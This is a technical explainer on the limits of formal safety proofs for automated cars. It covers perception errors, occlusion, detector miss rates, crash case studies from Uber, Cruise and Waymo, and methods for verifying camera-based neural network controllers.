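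In one simulation, the automated car had to join a main road while a container blocked its view to one side. When the software did not account for hidden traffic, the car drove on at full speed, detected an approaching vehicle after 2.1 seconds and braked too late. When the software included the phantom vehicle in its calculation, the car had slowed to about 2.4 m/s (9 km/h) by the time it could see far enough. It stopped if a vehicle was coming and could otherwise continue.

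The method was too cautious when a passing car briefly hid a lane. The software kept no record that it had just seen part of the lane empty, so it assumed the full range of possible vehicles again. Newer planners keep such a record. The planner in *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) tracks where hidden road users could still be and also plans for what the car may see next. In a simulated scene, this made the car less cautious while keeping the guarantee. *OcclusionCBF* (2026) turns predictions about hidden obstacles into a barrier-function filter that works with any planner.

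All of these methods depend on knowing which areas the sensors can actually see. Orzechowski and colleagues state that their proof relies on the map, the car's position on it, and the reliable detection of both obstacles and hidden areas. In their simulations, perception was perfect within 50 metres. If the software fails to detect a pedestrian in plain view, the method treats that space as visible and empty, and places no phantom road user there.

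### How often do researchers state these assumptions?

In *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025) collected the assumptions behind published guarantees for cyber-physical systems (software-controlled machines such as cars, drones and robots). They extracted 321 guarantees and 423 assumptions from 104 papers published from 2014 to 2024, then labelled each assumption by subject. Of the labels, 53.8% concerned the mathematical model, and 8.5% concerned sensing and perception together.

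Safety was the most common kind of guarantee, yet perception accounted for a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety guarantees than of those behind guarantees of feasibility (whether a valid plan exists) or performance. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin conclude that many analyses implicitly assume accurate sensing. As a counterexample, they cite a 2021 paper by Yang and Ozay, whose safety proof specifies how many measurements may be missing in any window of a given length, a condition an engineer can test on a real sensor.

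The percentages are only a rough guide. The survey covers many kinds of machine, its labels were assigned by hand, and some assumptions about perception may have been counted under the broad label for modelling assumptions. The survey probably over-represents theory papers, and page limits may explain some omissions. A stated assumption can also remain untested. The cruise-control proofs in the previous section explicitly leave out sensor noise or defer it to future work, so a reader knows that the condition exists but not whether any real sensor meets it. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin ask researchers to state the noise, delay, dropouts and detection rates that their guarantees can tolerate, and to show how the results change when the sensors perform worse.

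## How does learned perception break those requirements?

The proofs hold only if perception reports every relevant road user and its errors stay within known limits. Engineers can often establish such limits for a conventional sensor, because it measures one physical quantity and they can check it against a more accurate instrument. For a neural network, developers usually have only an average score on a set of test images.

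### No definition to check the network against

Verifying a program requires a specification that states the correct output for every input. A lane-keeping car as a whole is easy to specify, because it must not leave its lane. A specification for its lane detector, however, would have to state which images show the car 0.3 metres left of the lane centre. The detector LaneNet receives images of 512 by 256 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so every input is a list of 393,216 numbers. Nobody has a formula that sorts these lists by the car's position in its lane and still works with shadows, worn paint and wet tarmac. *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception* (Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues, 2021) calls the correctness of such networks "hard if not impossible to specify".

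Developers specify what a perception network should detect with examples instead of a definition. People mark the lane lines or pedestrians in many images, and the developers count how often the network agrees with those labels. This count doesn't guarantee that the network will be right on other images. Verification tools can prove that the network's output hardly changes for any image very similar to a given one, but a pedestrian who takes a single step changes the image by more than these tools can usually cover.

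The camera is just as hard to specify. Hsieh and colleagues point out that nobody knows all the conditions that affect an image, or exactly how they affect it, so they don't try to prove anything about that step.

### A missed car is not a large error

A larger set can cover an error in the distance to a car, but not a car that perception doesn't report. A temporary miss can at least be converted into distance. In the car-following example, the ego vehicle needs a gap of 18.3 metres at 20 m/s. Suppose that perception misses the lead car for the first T seconds of its braking, and that the ego vehicle holds its speed until it can react. It then travels another 20T metres before it brakes, so the required gap is

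18.3 + 20T metres.

A miss of 1 second raises the required gap to 38.3 metres. At a gap of 40 metres, the longest tolerable miss is (40 − 18.3)/20, or about 1.1 seconds. If the miss lasts 2 seconds, the ego vehicle hits the stopped lead car at 14.8 m/s (53 km/h). The measurement errors in the previous section, 2 metres and 1 m/s, added 4.4 metres to the required gap, which is as much as a miss of 0.22 seconds adds.

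Assuming the car holds its speed is optimistic, because a cruise control that detects no car ahead will accelerate towards the speed the driver has set. If it accelerates at 2 m/s² during a one-second miss, the required gap is 47.3 metres. If perception never reports the lead car, no gap is large enough.

The opposite error is a phantom, an object that perception detects where nothing exists. It doesn't invalidate the proof that the ego vehicle won't hit anything, because an extra obstacle can only make the safety check reject more plans. But the car may brake unnecessarily in front of other traffic. In July 2026 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) closed an evaluation of unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas, citing a low demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). This is some evidence that phantoms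 are less dangerous than misses, although unexpected braking can have other causes.

A detector reports an object when its confidence score is above a threshold. Developers can lower the threshold to miss fewer real objects, but the detector will then report more objects that don't exist. Raising the threshold has the opposite effect.

### Detection depends on distance, speed and light

In *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025), Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues measured how often YOLO11, a recent version of the YOLO detector, recognises a stationary car. In the CARLA simulator, they drove towards a red Toyota Prius 500 times at 6 m/s, starting about 210 metres away, and collected 181,000 detection results. They then estimated a separate detection rate for each 5-metre range of distance, because a single rate would hide differences between distances.

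A second experiment used an invented detector whose detection rate fell with distance along a fixed curve, from 92% at 10 metres to 50% at 35 metres and 18% at 50 metres. The average score of such a detector depends mainly on how many distant cars the test images contain. When a car approaches an obstacle, the rate that matters is the one at the distance where the car must start braking.

Cleaveland and colleagues also connected YOLO11 to an emergency braking system. The simulated car started 50 metres from the Prius at 20 m/s and crashed in 330 of 500 runs. Steady braking at 4.4 m/s² from the start would have stopped it 5 metres short of the Prius, the minimum distance they had set. The controller contributed to the crashes because it had no memory and released the brakes whenever the detector missed the Prius, so the crash rate is not an estimate for real cars. It does show how much an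 unreliable detector can reduce safety in a closed loop.

The researchers then used the detection data to predict the probability of a safe stop. When they used the measured rate in each distance band without adjustment, the predicted range never contained the true probability, however wide or narrow the bands were. Their own method widens each rate into a range to allow for limited data and for changes within a band, and its predictions did contain the true probability.

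Besides distance, speed and angle can affect perception error. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) points out that camera images may blur at high speed and that lidar beams may bounce off surfaces at certain angles. An error limit established at 10 m/s may therefore be wrong at 30 m/s. Speed and angle are part of the car's state, so a proof can use different limits for different speeds and angles. For fog and low sun, which are not part of the state, the car would need another reliable measurement to know which limit applies.

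### Errors that last

Suppose a detector finds the lead car in 90% of images. At ten images per second, it has to miss 11 in a row to exceed the 1.1-second limit at a gap of 40 metres. If misses were independent, the chance of missing any particular 11 images would be one in 100 billion. But if the detector always finds nine cars out of ten and never finds the tenth, perhaps because that car carries an unusual load, the average is still 90% and the ego vehicle fails to brake for one car in ten.

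Real detectors lie between these extremes. Two images taken a tenth of a second apart are nearly identical, so a network that misses a car in one will often miss it in the next. Geng and colleagues note that observations at successive time steps depend on one another, so standard statistical bounds don't directly apply to a whole drive.

Lane detection has the same problem. Suppose the lane detector in the lane-keeping example is always wrong by 1 metre. If the error switches between left and right every tenth of a second, a car that starts at rest in the centre moves only about 2 centimetres. If the error stays on one side, the car's wheels reach the line after 3.4 seconds. Old lane markings next to new ones can cause this kind of lasting error, and averaging more images doesn't remove it.

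### Unfamiliar views and deliberate changes

The controller partly determines what the camera records. In the simulations by Dean, Matni and colleagues, a vehicle with a standard controller moved away from the conditions covered by its training data until perception failed. On the road, hard braking tips the camera downwards, and during a swerve the camera records the lane at an angle rare in normal driving. A fail-safe trajectory may require these same manoeuvres, so the car may have to rely on its perception in situations where developers have collected few images.

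People can also change a scene on purpose. Hsieh and colleagues describe the decision boundaries of these networks as fragile, meaning that a small change to the input can change the output completely. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put black and white stickers on a stop sign, and a research network classified it as a speed limit sign in 84.8% of the video frames recorded from a moving car. The result doesn't carry over directly to a commercial car, which has other sensors and a map. But an attacker can choose an error that always points the same way, which is the worst case for the lane-keeping car. Nobody has a general limit on how large an error a sticker can cause.

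### Tempe, 2018

Perception detects and classifies objects, prediction estimates where they will go, and planning decides what the ego vehicle does. Separating the three helps identify what failed in a real crash.

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test its driving software killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and published the full sequence in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

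The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classified her as a vehicle. Over the next four seconds it switched several times between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", but never classified her as a pedestrian. With each change it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't calculate where she was heading and usually predicted that she would stay where she was. When a classification of "vehicle" or "bicycle" lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the lane next to the Volvo's.

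The software first placed her partly in the Volvo's path 1.5 seconds before impact, and planned to steer around her. At 1.2 seconds, steering around her was no longer possible. The software then suppressed braking for one second, because Uber was worried that the car would react violently to false alarms. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before impact, and the Volvo hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

The Volvo had detected her early enough to stop. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and its rate of increase to 5 m/s² per second. Within these limits, a car at 45 mph needs about 42 metres to stop, so the Volvo had to start braking no later than about 2.1 seconds before impact, which was 3.5 seconds after it first detected her.

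The software met Althoff and Dolan's assumption that it detects the relevant road user, but violated their assumption that the model of other road users covers everything they can do. All three parts of the software contributed: perception kept changing the classification, prediction discarded the history, and planning delayed the braking. NTSB gives the probable cause as the human operator being distracted by a phone, and finds that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

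A set-based prediction could have avoided part of the problem by including every position that a pedestrian, cyclist or car could reach from the object's location. A change of classification would then not have mattered, but the car would also have slowed for many objects that never move. Uber made a smaller change, so that the software keeps an object's history when its classification changes. It also allowed maximum braking when a collision is no longer avoidable.

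### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over with her underneath, dragging her about 6 metres.

Cruise recalled the software of 950 vehicles the following month. It told NHTSA in its recall report that the software had wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and therefore tried to move the car out of traffic. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to analyse the crash, found that the woman's legs were still visible to one of the side cameras but the software was no longer tracking her.

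Perception failed twice, first misjudging the collision and then losing track of a road user who was touching the car. Planning then applied its rule for side impacts. The crash violated the assumption that the sensors detect everyone who matters. It also exposes a weakness in proofs that end with the car at rest. This car had already stopped, but it left that safe state because its rules called for a better stopping place. Before a car moves off again, it needs to detect what is underneath it, where most of its sensors can't see.

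### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recall reports to NHTSA cover a longer series of failures, most of them without injuries. In December 2023 two of its cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. A tow truck was pulling the pickup backwards and at an angle, so it stuck out into the next lane. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), which covers 444 vehicles, attributes the collisions to an incorrect prediction of the pickup's motion. Again the model of other road users was too narrow. A model in which vehicles go where their wheels point, for example, doesn't cover a vehicle that is being dragged. As the second collision shows, errors can repeat across a fleet as well as over time, since every car with the same software may make the same mistake.

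In May 2024 a Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in a Phoenix alley while pulling over at low speed. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024), which covers 672 vehicles, the perception system had assigned the pole a low "damage score", and the map lacked a hard road edge between the pole and the drivable surface. The software had detected the pole, but a safety proof is no use if the planner doesn't treat a detected object as something to avoid. The blog post *the waymo utility pole crash* (2024) suggests that the car crashed because it was pulling over where there was a pole, and that it would have driven down the middle of the alley without trouble. It also asks how the low score got through reviews, simulation and road testing.

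Waymo's cars have repeatedly hit thin obstacles. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) covers 1,212 vehicles and refers to 16 collisions with chains, gates and similar barriers between December 2022 and December 2024. Waymo attributes the collisions to how the software detected the objects or responded to them, so either perception or planning may have been at fault. According to a crash report to NHTSA, a Waymo car in Atlanta slowed and steered left for a fallen utility line in November 2025 but still hit it. The car had evidently detected the line but misjudged how to get past it. According to a later report to NHTSA, another Waymo car drove straight into a hanging line at 32 mph in April 2026, so it may not have detected the line at all.

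Better perception would not have prevented every failure. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) concerns cars that stopped or were about to stop for a school bus, then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) concerns cars on faster roads that detected a flooded lane and slowed down but didn't stop. Both descriptions suggest planning faults, which trying to prove the planner safe might have revealed, even assuming perfect sensors.

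The largest current problem is freeway construction. In April and May 2026, Waymo cars entered construction zones 13 times, six in the Phoenix area and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area, according to The Washington Times (2026). According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards or failed to recognise the zone, so the fault may lie in planning, perception or both. The recall covers 3,871 vehicles, according to NHTSA's *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026).

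The corrections didn't end the problem. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways starting 11 November 2026 (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Three Waymo cars had entered a closed section of Highway 101, and another had tried to pass police officers who were holding back traffic. Waymo says that nobody was hurt and no collision occurred on Highway 101. The company then stopped driving on freeways in all its markets, according to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. Later in November it filed two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where people direct traffic (The Machine Record, *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*).

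When a proof is limited to an operational design domain, perception has to establish whether the proof applies, as well as supply the measurements it uses. The freeway example in the ISO 14812 vocabulary excludes construction, so a proof for that domain wouldn't cover construction zones. The exclusion protects the car only if the car recognises a construction zone in time to stay out.

### Tesla in poor visibility

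Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" system requires a human driver to supervise it. NHTSA began investigating how the system performs in poor visibility in October 2024, after four crashes, and the investigation initially covered about 2.4 million cars, according to Xinhua's *美国将调查近290万辆“完全自动驾驶”特斯拉汽车* (2026). By July 2026 it covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to the Chinese technology outlet 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), which cites the website Electrek. The investigation had also become an engineering analysis, the last stage before NHTSA either closes a case or seeks a recall.

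In these crashes, sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras. If NHTSA confirms that this was the cause, perception broke the assumption that the sensor range is known. If fog or glare reduces the range from 50 metres to 20, the speed limit calculated in the previous section falls from 78 km/h to 46. To slow down in time, the software has to detect that its cameras have become less reliable.

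### When can the loop absorb an error?

Hsieh and colleagues argue that a closed loop can be more robust than the network inside it. The physical world changes smoothly, and a car moves only a short distance between two images, so an occasional wrong classification may have no effect. Short errors fit this argument, since at a gap of 40 metres and ten images per second, the ego vehicle can tolerate ten misses in a row.

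Giving the software a memory of what it has detected also helps. Without one, as in the experiment by Cleaveland and colleagues, every missed detection interrupts the braking. Suppose a car brakes at 6 m/s² but misses the obstacle in 20% of images, spread evenly. Its average braking falls to 4.8 m/s², and its stopping distance from 20 m/s grows from 33 to 42 metres. If the software keeps each object on its list for half a second after the last detection, isolated misses no longer interrupt the braking. The Uber software had such a memory, but it erased an object's history each time the object's classification changed. Memory can't help either with an object the car has never detected, and it makes phantom objects last longer.

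Another defence is to combine sensors that fail in different ways. Radar works in glare and dust that can blind a camera. Tesla announced in May 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y, and NHTSA has now demanded the records behind an internal Tesla document whose title translates roughly as "radar saves us", according to 快科技.

The benefit of using several sensors depends on how independent their failures are. If a camera, a radar and a lidar each miss 1% of objects independently, all three miss the same object once in a million cases. But if each sensor misses half of all objects in one situation out of a thousand, such as very heavy rain, all three miss the same object at least 125 times in a million, even if their failures are otherwise independent.

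Using several kinds of sensor also doesn't correct an error made after their data are combined. Uber's test car had cameras, radar and lidar, and its software reported no sensor failure during the trip. Waymo's cars carry all three as well, but confirming a pole's position with a second sensor doesn't correct a low damage score for the pole.

When a car's three sensors disagree, the software needs a rule for deciding whether an object is there. If one sensor's detection is enough, the car misses fewer objects but brakes for false detections from any of the three. Requiring at least two to agree reduces false braking, but the car may then ignore a pedestrian whom only the lidar has detected.

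## Can the camera and the neural network be verified directly?

The proofs described so far assume a limit on the perception error, such as the limit on w in the lane-keeping example. A more ambitious approach includes the camera and the neural network in the proof instead. Reachability analysis starts from a set of positions and computes every image the camera could record from them, every command the network could give for those images, and every position those commands could lead to. The network is easier to include than the camera because engineers know all its weights, whereas someone has to specify which images the camera could record.

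### Pushing a set through a network

Each neuron in a network multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results, and applies a simple function to the sum. The most common function, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. A verifier carries out the same steps, layer by layer, on ranges instead of single numbers.

Take a tiny network whose input is two pixels with brightness p and q, each between 0.4 and 0.6:

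a = ReLU(p + q), b = ReLU(p − q), output = a − b.

Here a lies between 0.8 and 1.2. The difference p − q lies between −0.2 and 0.2, so b lies between 0 and 0.2, and the output lies between 0.6 and 1.2. This method, interval bound propagation, is fast and never leaves out a possible output, but its lower limit here is too low, since the true minimum is 0.8. The method gives 0.6 because it combines the lowest a with the highest b, which cannot occur together. When a is 0.8, both pixels are at 0.4, and b is 0 instead of 0.2.

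Linear bounds keep track of how a and b depend on the same pixels. Between −0.2 and 0.2, ReLU(z) is never above the line z/2 + 0.1. Substituting p − q for z gives

output ≥ (p + q) − (p − q)/2 − 0.1 = p/2 + 3q/2 − 0.1,

which is at least 0.7. If the verifier then treats p ≥ q and p < q as separate cases, each ReLU becomes a straight line and the limit rises to the exact value, 0.8. The verifier alpha-beta-CROWN, which also checks Lyapunov functions, combines linear bounds with this kind of splitting.

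In a large network the error in the bounds grows from layer to layer. In a closed loop it also grows over time, because each step starts from the oversized set that the previous step produced.

### Why a ball of pixel changes is not enough

Many of these verifiers were designed to check whether a network's output can change when every pixel changes by at most a small amount ε. The images within that limit form a "ball" around the original image, which represents camera noise well but not changes in position or weather.

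Suppose a white lane line has brightness 1 and the tarmac 0.2. When the car moves sideways, the pixels that the line newly covers or uncovers change by 0.8. A ball around the original image must have an ε of at least 0.8 to include the new one. But it then includes images of bare tarmac and of the line anywhere else, so no single lane position is correct for all of them. With an ε of 0.01, the ball excludes the new image. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) points out that even a slight change of camera angle can alter every pixel.

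Fog also changes most of the image, but it changes the pixels together, in a pattern that depends mainly on the fog's density and the distance to each object. A useful description of possible images therefore starts from a few such quantities. Researchers replace the camera or lidar with a surrogate model, a function that turns the state, and sometimes a few extra numbers, into a sensor reading. The surrogate and the network together form a single function that maps a few variables to a command, and a verifier can analyse this function.

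### A racing car in a corridor

Lidar is easier to model than a camera because it measures distances, which follow from geometry. If a wall is d metres away and a ray meets it at an angle φ from the perpendicular, the measured distance should be d/cos φ. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020), in *Case Study*, verified a small racing car that uses lidar to drive through corridors with right-angled turns.

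This simple formula can magnify uncertainty. With a wall 1 metre away, a ray at 75 degrees measures 3.86 metres and a ray at 76 degrees measures 4.13, so one degree of uncertainty in the car's heading becomes 27 centimetres of uncertainty in the measured distance. Near a corner, a ray may hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately.

The car's state has four variables: its two position coordinates, speed and heading. A network with two hidden layers of 64 or 128 neurons turns the lidar readings into a steering command. The throttle stays constant, and the car reaches about 2.4 m/s. It may start anywhere in a strip 20 centimetres wide and must stay at least 30 centimetres from the walls for seven seconds, long enough to take one corner.

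The verifier, Verisig, divided the strip into slices at most half a centimetre wide. When the network used 21 lidar rays, a successful proof took on average between 1 and 2.4 hours per slice. With 41 rays it took an average of 3.3 hours, and two of the 100 slices were still unfinished after 24 hours. With 61 rays no proof succeeded. The full lidar scan has 1,081 rays. Verisig spent about a tenth of the computing time on the network and the rest on the models of the car and the lidar.

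Ivanov's team then drove the 12 controllers that used 21 rays, ten times each, in a real corridor with the same dimensions. With most reflective surfaces covered, 109 of the 120 runs were safe. The seven verified controllers were safe at almost the same rate (64 of 70 runs) as the five the team had failed to verify (45 of 50), yet Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification correlates strongly with safe driving under these conditions.

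With the reflective surfaces uncovered, only 76 of the 120 runs were safe. One verified controller crashed in all ten of its runs, and another was safe in only two of ten. A ray that hits a shiny surface can bounce away, and the lidar then reports open space where there is a wall. The proofs were still mathematically valid, but d/cos φ no longer described what the lidar measured. When the researchers removed five rays around the corner in simulation, the controller that had crashed in every real run was safe in only 24% of the simulated ones. Engineers can therefore add this fault to the model, but the researchers could not train a network that coped with it.

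### Letting a network imitate the camera

No simple formula gives the image of an arbitrary scene, so in *Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2022), Katz, Corso and colleagues trained a conditional generative adversarial network (cGAN) to produce the images. Its generator turns a state and a few random numbers into an image, while a second network learns to tell generated images from real ones. Training continues until the two kinds are hard to distinguish. The random numbers, called latent variables, represent whatever the state leaves out, such as light or marks on the ground. The proof then covers every image the generator can produce for a given position, instead of every image a camera could record there.

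They applied this to an aircraft taxiing at 5 m/s. Its state has two variables, the distance from the centre line and the heading error. A network estimates both from an image once a second, and a simple rule sets the steering. Cai, Fan and Bak repeated the analysis in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-Based Neural Network Control Systems*, with two latent variables and eight network layers, including the generator's. The method divides the states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, a verifier bounds the steering command and marks all the cells the aircraft could reach next. When the aircraft started within 10 metres of the centre line and 10 degrees of the right heading, the set of reachable cells shrank and stopped changing after 22 seconds of simulated time. The 661 cells that remained form an invariant set near the centre line.

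Much of this set consisted of states the aircraft could not reach. The original method combines the worst position in a cell with the worst steering command for that cell, even if the two never occur together. It also enlarges the result to whole cells at every step. Cai and colleagues tracked which command belongs to which position and analysed two steps at a time as one larger network. These changes reduced the final set to 240 cells.

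In the second example, a car approaches a stationary vehicle, and the state consists of the distance and the speed. Because of the rounding, analysing one step at a time proved no state safe. Each cell is 60 centimetres long. A car moving at 0.3 m/s covers only 1.5 centimetres in a control step of 0.05 seconds, but the method marks the whole next cell as reachable. After about 100 steps, or five seconds, a car that started 60 metres away therefore appears to reach the stationary vehicle.

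With three steps at a time, the verifier proved 2,669 of the 10,000 cells safe. Simulations found crashes starting from another 3,463, and the remaining 3,868 were undecided. When the controller acted five times a second instead of 20, the undecided share fell from 39% to 3.5%, because the car moved farther in each step and rounding mattered less. The number of cells with crashes rose by 4.4%, so the car became easier to verify but slightly less safe. The largest version analysed had 22 convolutional layers, the usual building blocks of image networks, and two attention layers, which language models also use. The verifier left 7.8% of its cells undecided.

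### One image for each state

Latent variables have no physical meaning, so nobody can say whether a range from −0.8 to 0.8 includes wet tarmac. In *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, Geng, Li and colleagues (2025) removed them by using a surrogate that produces exactly one image for each state. Its training gives more weight to the pixels that influence the controller and penalises any difference between the controller's responses to the generated and original images. On four tasks, this made the computed range of the safety margin 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with a cGAN.

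One of the tasks uses the driving simulator CARLA. A car starts 6 to 8 metres behind a stopped vehicle at 6 to 6.4 m/s. Within 20 steps of 0.1 seconds, it must come to within 3.5 metres of the vehicle without hitting it. The four state variables are distance, speed and two unknown constants of the brakes. The images are greyscale and measure 96 × 96 pixels, and the controller has two convolutional and two ordinary layers. After 800 seconds of computing, the verifier had not decided 56% of the starting set.

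Tighter bounds took longer to compute. On small sets of starting states for this task, interval bounds took 0.13 seconds per set and confined the safety margin to a range 2 metres wide. The linear bounds that Geng and colleagues chose took 1.9 seconds and narrowed the range to 0.6 metres. The tightest method narrowed it to 0.2 metres but took 149 seconds, and covering all the starting states requires thousands of these calculations.

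Removing the latent variables also narrows the proof. If each state has only one image, the proof covers only one kind of light, one road surface and one appearance of the vehicle ahead. Some of the improvement therefore comes from leaving out the variation that makes perception difficult. Geng and Li's team acknowledge that their surrogate may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds and large changes in lighting.

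### Images from geometry

If engineers know the exact shape and colour of everything in a scene, computer graphics can supply the image without any training. Habeeb, Deka and colleagues, in *Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems*, describe a scene as a collection of coloured triangles. A corner that is x metres to the side of the camera and z metres ahead appears in pixel column

⌊l·x / (s·z)⌋,

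where l is the focal length, s is the width of a pixel on the sensor, and the brackets mean rounding down. Because of the rounding, a very small movement of the camera leaves the image exactly the same. The network then gives the same command throughout the region, so running it once covers every position there. The verifier needs no bounds on the network, which can be of any size.

However, the regions are tiny. With the paper's example camera, one pixel covers 3.7 millimetres of an object 10 metres away. A sideways movement of that size therefore moves every corner at that distance into another pixel, and in a scene with many corners the image changes after a much smaller movement. Habeeb and colleagues applied the method to a simulated drone with three position variables and a fixed orientation, in scenes of around 100 triangles.

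Habeeb, D'Souza and colleagues acknowledge in *Interval Image Abstraction for Verification of Camera-Based Autonomous Systems* that finding all the regions is intractable for complex scenes. They instead calculate an interval image, which gives each pixel a range of colours wide enough to cover every view from a region. A verifier passes these ranges through the network, and the software splits the region if the result is inconclusive. The method worked in scenes with tens of thousands of edges. An interval image is much tighter than a ball of pixel changes, because pixels that stay the same keep a single colour. But it treats the pixels as independent, so it includes many images that no camera could record.

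Estornell and colleagues preserve more of the relationships between pixels. They divide a scene into separate objects and describe how each one shifts, turns or changes size as the state changes. They calculate linear bounds for every pixel that depend on these movements, then layer the objects to get bounds for the whole image. They tested the method on three standard control problems, including a pole balancing on a cart and a two-jointed arm with four state variables. The controllers were six-layer networks that took colour images of up to 100 × 100 pixels as input. Bounding the largest images took between 4 and 26 seconds, and the reachable sets remained useful for several time steps. The method requires a scene that can be divided into objects with known movements. Lane lines and the back of a lorry might qualify, but shadows and reflections on a wet road would be harder to handle.

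Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026), in *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, use geometry to build a network with a known error limit instead of checking an existing one. Their network estimates where a camera is relative to a flat object of known shape, such as a road sign. They generate the sign's black-and-white image for a grid of camera positions and angles, and measure the network's largest error on the grid, ε. For positions between grid points they add a margin:

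error ≤ (δ + η)(L₁·L₂ + 1) + ε.

Here η is the grid spacing and δ is the greatest distance between two positions that give the same image. L₁ limits how fast the image changes as the camera moves, and L₂ limits how fast the estimate changes with the image. The grid for a slow-vehicle sign seen from 0.35 to 1.5 metres away had 1.58 million points. With η = 50 mm, δ = 0, L₁ = 1, L₂ = 0.165 and ε = 375 mm, the limit is 434 mm. The limit for the angle is 21.8 degrees.

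The derivation of the 434-millimetre margin needs correcting because it assumes a finite L₁. A pixel in a black-and-white image can flip after an arbitrarily small movement, and no finite L₁ is valid at those points. Most of the margin, however, comes from the measured error ε. The network's position estimates are also coarse, with a median error of 57 millimetres, compared with 4 for a classical geometric method. But the classical method gave a usable answer for only 86% of the test positions, while the network gave one for all of them.

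Santa Cruz and colleagues allow for a limited number of wrong pixels, but not for a large object in front of the sign or a general change in lighting. Each guarantee covers a single image and does not account for a controller or a moving car. Still, the control proofs need this kind of error limit from perception, and with it they could treat the network like a conventional sensor.

### Checking only the last layers

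Another way to avoid modelling the camera is to ignore the image and the early layers of the network. Cheng, Huang and colleagues did this in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2019) for a network developed by Audi that takes a camera image and suggests the next point and direction for the car to follow. They wanted to prove, for example, that the network never suggests going far to the left when the road bends to the right.

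In one study, researchers started the analysis at a layer near the output, where a few numbers summarise the image. They defined "the road bends to the right" by training a small classifier to recognise such bends from these numbers. They also assumed that the numbers stay within the ranges seen on training images, an assumption that software in the car can monitor. A verifier then searched for numbers within those ranges that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend and that make the network steer far left.

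The verifier found no counterexample for this property, so the proof succeeded under the assumption. But the verifier could not rule out that the network suggests driving straight on in a right-hand bend, and the proof doesn't cover bends that the classifier fails to recognise. For some properties, such as traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than guessing, because the late layers no longer contained that information. The analysis covers only the response to one image, so it has no time horizon and doesn't show where the car ends up.

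### Searching for failures in a simulator

In *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2023), Chakraborty and Bansal use reachability to look for failures. They divide the states into a grid, render the camera image at each grid point in a simulator, and record the network's command. Because these commands are already known when they solve the Hamilton-Jacobi equation, the computer doesn't have to search for the ego vehicle's best action, as it did in the game between two cars, and the size of the network hardly matters. The solution estimates all the states from which the vehicle will fail. Engineers can replay those cases and study the images that misled the network. Chakraborty and Bansal applied the method to an indoor robot and a taxiing aircraft.

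A failure that recurs in the replay is a real fault of the simulated system. Finding no failure doesn't prove the system safe, because the method examines only the images at the grid points and interpolates between them. A shadow may cross the lane line between two grid points and change the command completely. A verifier's bounds, by contrast, cover every point in between. The method's results are also limited to the lighting it searched, so a search under a midday sun doesn't cover dusk.

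Even a complete search would not account for the differences between the simulator and the road. Habeeb and Deka's paper cites a comparison in which 62.5% of the runs that were unsafe in simulation were also unsafe on a real track, and 93.3% of the runs that were safe in simulation were also safe on the track. Simulation was therefore a useful guide, but about one in 15 runs that were safe in the simulator was unsafe on the track.

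### Testing the surrogate against real images

The systems in these studies are far smaller than the perception system of a car on the road. The controller in the CARLA braking task has about 37,000 weights and receives 9,216 pixel values. The lane detector LaneNet receives 393,216 values, and the smallest version of the detector YOLO11 has about 2.6 million weights. None of the closed-loop proofs has more than four state variables, while Althoff and Dolan's model of a car has seven before any other road user is added. Verifiers have improved considerably since the racing-car study, and this gap may continue to narrow, but a faster verifier doesn't make the surrogate more accurate.

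Engineers can test surrogates against real images. Geng and Li's team ran a similar test with images from the simulator. In the braking task, where the brake command ranges from 0 to 1, the command for an image generated by their surrogate differed from the command for the original image by 0.025 on average, compared with 0.12 for the cGAN. Such tests can show that one surrogate is better than another, and a single large difference is enough to reject a surrogate.

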